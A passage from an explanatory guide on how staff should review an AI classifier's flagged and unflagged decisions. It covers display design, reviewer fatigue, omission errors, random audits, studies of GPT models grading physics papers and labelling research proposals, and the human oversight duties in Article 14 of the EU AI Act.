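| Two leading departments | Housing or Noise | Housing or Noise |
| All scores | .60, .39, .01 | .55, .23, .22 |

Showing the reviewer only the flag leaves their judgment most independent, and it did best in the camera experiment. But the reviewer then has to work out why the case is difficult. For case M, the letter about a broken window and late parties, showing the reviewer both departments would immediately suggest that the letter belongs to both.

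Showing two departments works for case A but is misleading for case B, because it leaves out Roads, which scores almost as high as Noise. If the office shows candidates, it should extend the list to include near ties and always offer "another department". Listing the candidates alphabetically would also avoid showing which one scored highest.

Showing reviewers all the scores gives them the most information, but they may take the scores at face value even if the scores are poorly calibrated. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately left scores and rankings off the screen, so their trial doesn't show whether scores would have helped.

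A reasonable compromise is to show the flag and the letter first, ask the reviewer to choose a department, and only then reveal the leading candidates. If the reviewer's choice isn't among them, they read the letter again. Bondi and colleagues point to work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on prompts that make people think before relying on AI advice. The sequence takes longer, and none of the experiments above tested it, so the office should try it on letters with known answers. The office would need about 1,500 reviews with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 57% to 62%.

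### Fatigue

Reviewers also get tired. Reading 120 flagged letters at three minutes each takes six hours, and flagged letters are harder than average. If the classifier is right about seven in ten of them, a tired reviewer may start to approve its choices by habit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on automated advice, and personal accountability reduced it.

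An office that sets its threshold by review capacity should measure that capacity by how many letters its staff can read carefully, not how many they can get through. It can check for fatigue by adding letters with known answers at random times and comparing reviewers' accuracy on them in the first and last hours of a shift. If accuracy falls late in the shift, flagging fewer letters could reduce total mistakes.

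### Trusting cases without a flag

People may also assume that a decision is right because it wasn't flagged. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this an omission error, which means failing to notice or act on a problem because the system didn't point it out. They give the example of pilots who rely on automated cues and stop looking for information themselves.

*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) shows how many errors can remain in unflagged cases. In the study, GPT-5.5 graded handwritten physics papers that human examiners had already marked. One set, from the camp that selects India's team for the International Physics Olympiad, had 1,898 question parts. The model gave each part a mark and a confidence label, so the flags were based on its stated confidence rather than a margin.

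The AI marked 1,724 parts with high confidence and didn't flag them for review. On 87 of these, or 5%, its mark differed from the official one by more than one point. The paper's overall figures imply about 150 such differences in total, which leaves about 60 among the 174 flagged parts. A flagged part was therefore roughly seven times as likely to have a large difference as an unflagged one, but an examiner who read only the flagged parts would have missed nearly 60% of the large differences.

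The official marks aren't perfect, although a second examiner checked each one before release. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the flags can help examiners decide what to inspect first, but an examiner still has to judge whether to accept a mark.

The same five students still made the team under the AI's total marks. A candidate's total combines many parts, so some errors cancel out and others are too small to change the result. But at the city office, a misclassified letter goes to the wrong department regardless of any errors on other letters. A 5% error rate among unflagged cases can therefore be acceptable for ranking candidates but too high for individual decisions.

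### Random audits

The office can estimate how many unflagged decisions are wrong by auditing a random sample, as described earlier. At 44 decisions a day, it will have checked 880 after four weeks. If about 3% of these are wrong, the estimate should be accurate to within about 1.1 percentage points.

An audit measures the error rate but removes very few of the errors. If the physics examiners had checked a random tenth of the 1,724 accepted parts, they would have expected to find about 9 of the 87 large differences. If an audit finds too many mistakes, the office has to raise the threshold, fix the classifier or review a whole group of cases.

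The person doing the audit should choose a department without seeing the classifier's choice. Mixing audit letters with flagged letters, without marking either, can encourage careful reading. But reviewers then don't know which letters were flagged, and that knowledge added 3.5 points of accuracy in the camera experiment. It may be simpler to have different people do the audits.

### From 8,642 proposals to 280

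A study of research funding shows how these steps can fit together. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, needed to label education research proposals as theoretical, practical or balanced (explicitly connecting theory with practice). Of their 8,715 proposals, 8,642 had enough text to classify.

1. GPT-4 gave each of the 8,642 proposals a label, or marked it "unclear", and stated its confidence from 0 to 1.
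2. The researchers provisionally kept the 7,681 labels with a confidence of at least .80. They flagged the other 961 proposals, which consisted of 567 with low confidence and 394 marked unclear.
3. GPT-4 read the 961 again, with instructions to compare the two likeliest labels and justify its choice. This gave 681 of them a usable label with a confidence of at least .80.
4. Two people independently labelled the remaining 280. They agreed on 232, and a third person settled the other 48. In the end, 28 proposals had too little information for any label.

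People therefore had to read only about 3% of the proposals. Like the physics flags, these flags came from stated confidence. The second pass focused on the top two labels, much as a margin does, and spared people 681 reviews. But the same model settled its own doubtful cases, and Gao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of those 681 labels separately. An office that copies this step should audit the cases it settles as a separate group.

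Gao and colleagues also checked the labels they had kept. Reviewers read a random sample of 150 of the 7,681 high-confidence proposals and accepted 139 of the labels, or 92.7%. If the same rate held for all 7,681, about 560 labels would be wrong, twice the number of proposals that people reviewed. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from about 320 to 970.

In another check, two experts labelled 600 proposals without seeing GPT-4's answers, and their final labels matched GPT-4's on 522 (87.0%). This sample also included some of the harder proposals that the system had flagged, which would lower agreement. But those made up only about a ninth of all labelled proposals, so they would explain the whole gap between the two checks only if agreement on them was about 40%. Part of the gap may be due to chance. Another likely reason is that people accept a label more readily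 when they can already see it, so audits should hide the classifier's choice.

Of the 78 mismatches among the 600 proposals, 57 were between "balanced" and one of the other two labels. The published totals add up only if all 567 low-confidence labels were "balanced", although the paper describes them as a mixture of all three. If the totals are right, a clearer definition of "balanced" might have removed many of the flags.

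### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Some organisations will also have a legal duty to provide human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
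- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These duties don't apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act, including a delay. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and that the duty of human oversight hasn't changed. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, gives the date for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, as August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes mostly cosmetic because they postpone the rules without fixing what Raposo sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

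The stand-alone rules cover eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services, so a program that grades exams would normally count as high-risk. One that only routes complaints probably wouldn't, because ordinary correspondence isn't one of the eight areas and the Act exempts many narrow procedural tasks.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The people overseeing a high-risk system could therefore use flags to choose which cases to read.

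Reviewing only the flagged cases would probably not be enough. A reviewer who sees only cases with small margins can't notice a fault that produces wrong decisions with large margins, and so can't properly watch for unexpected behaviour. The duty to stay aware of over-reliance also applies to unflagged decisions. It would be better to add random audits, give staff the authority to reopen any decision and stop the system, and train them on how the system fails. The clinician study suggests that the training should also cover what a deferral means, and that a single confirmation question may not be enough.

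An unflagged decision is fully automated if no person takes a meaningful part in it. If it has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts it and gives that person the right to human review.
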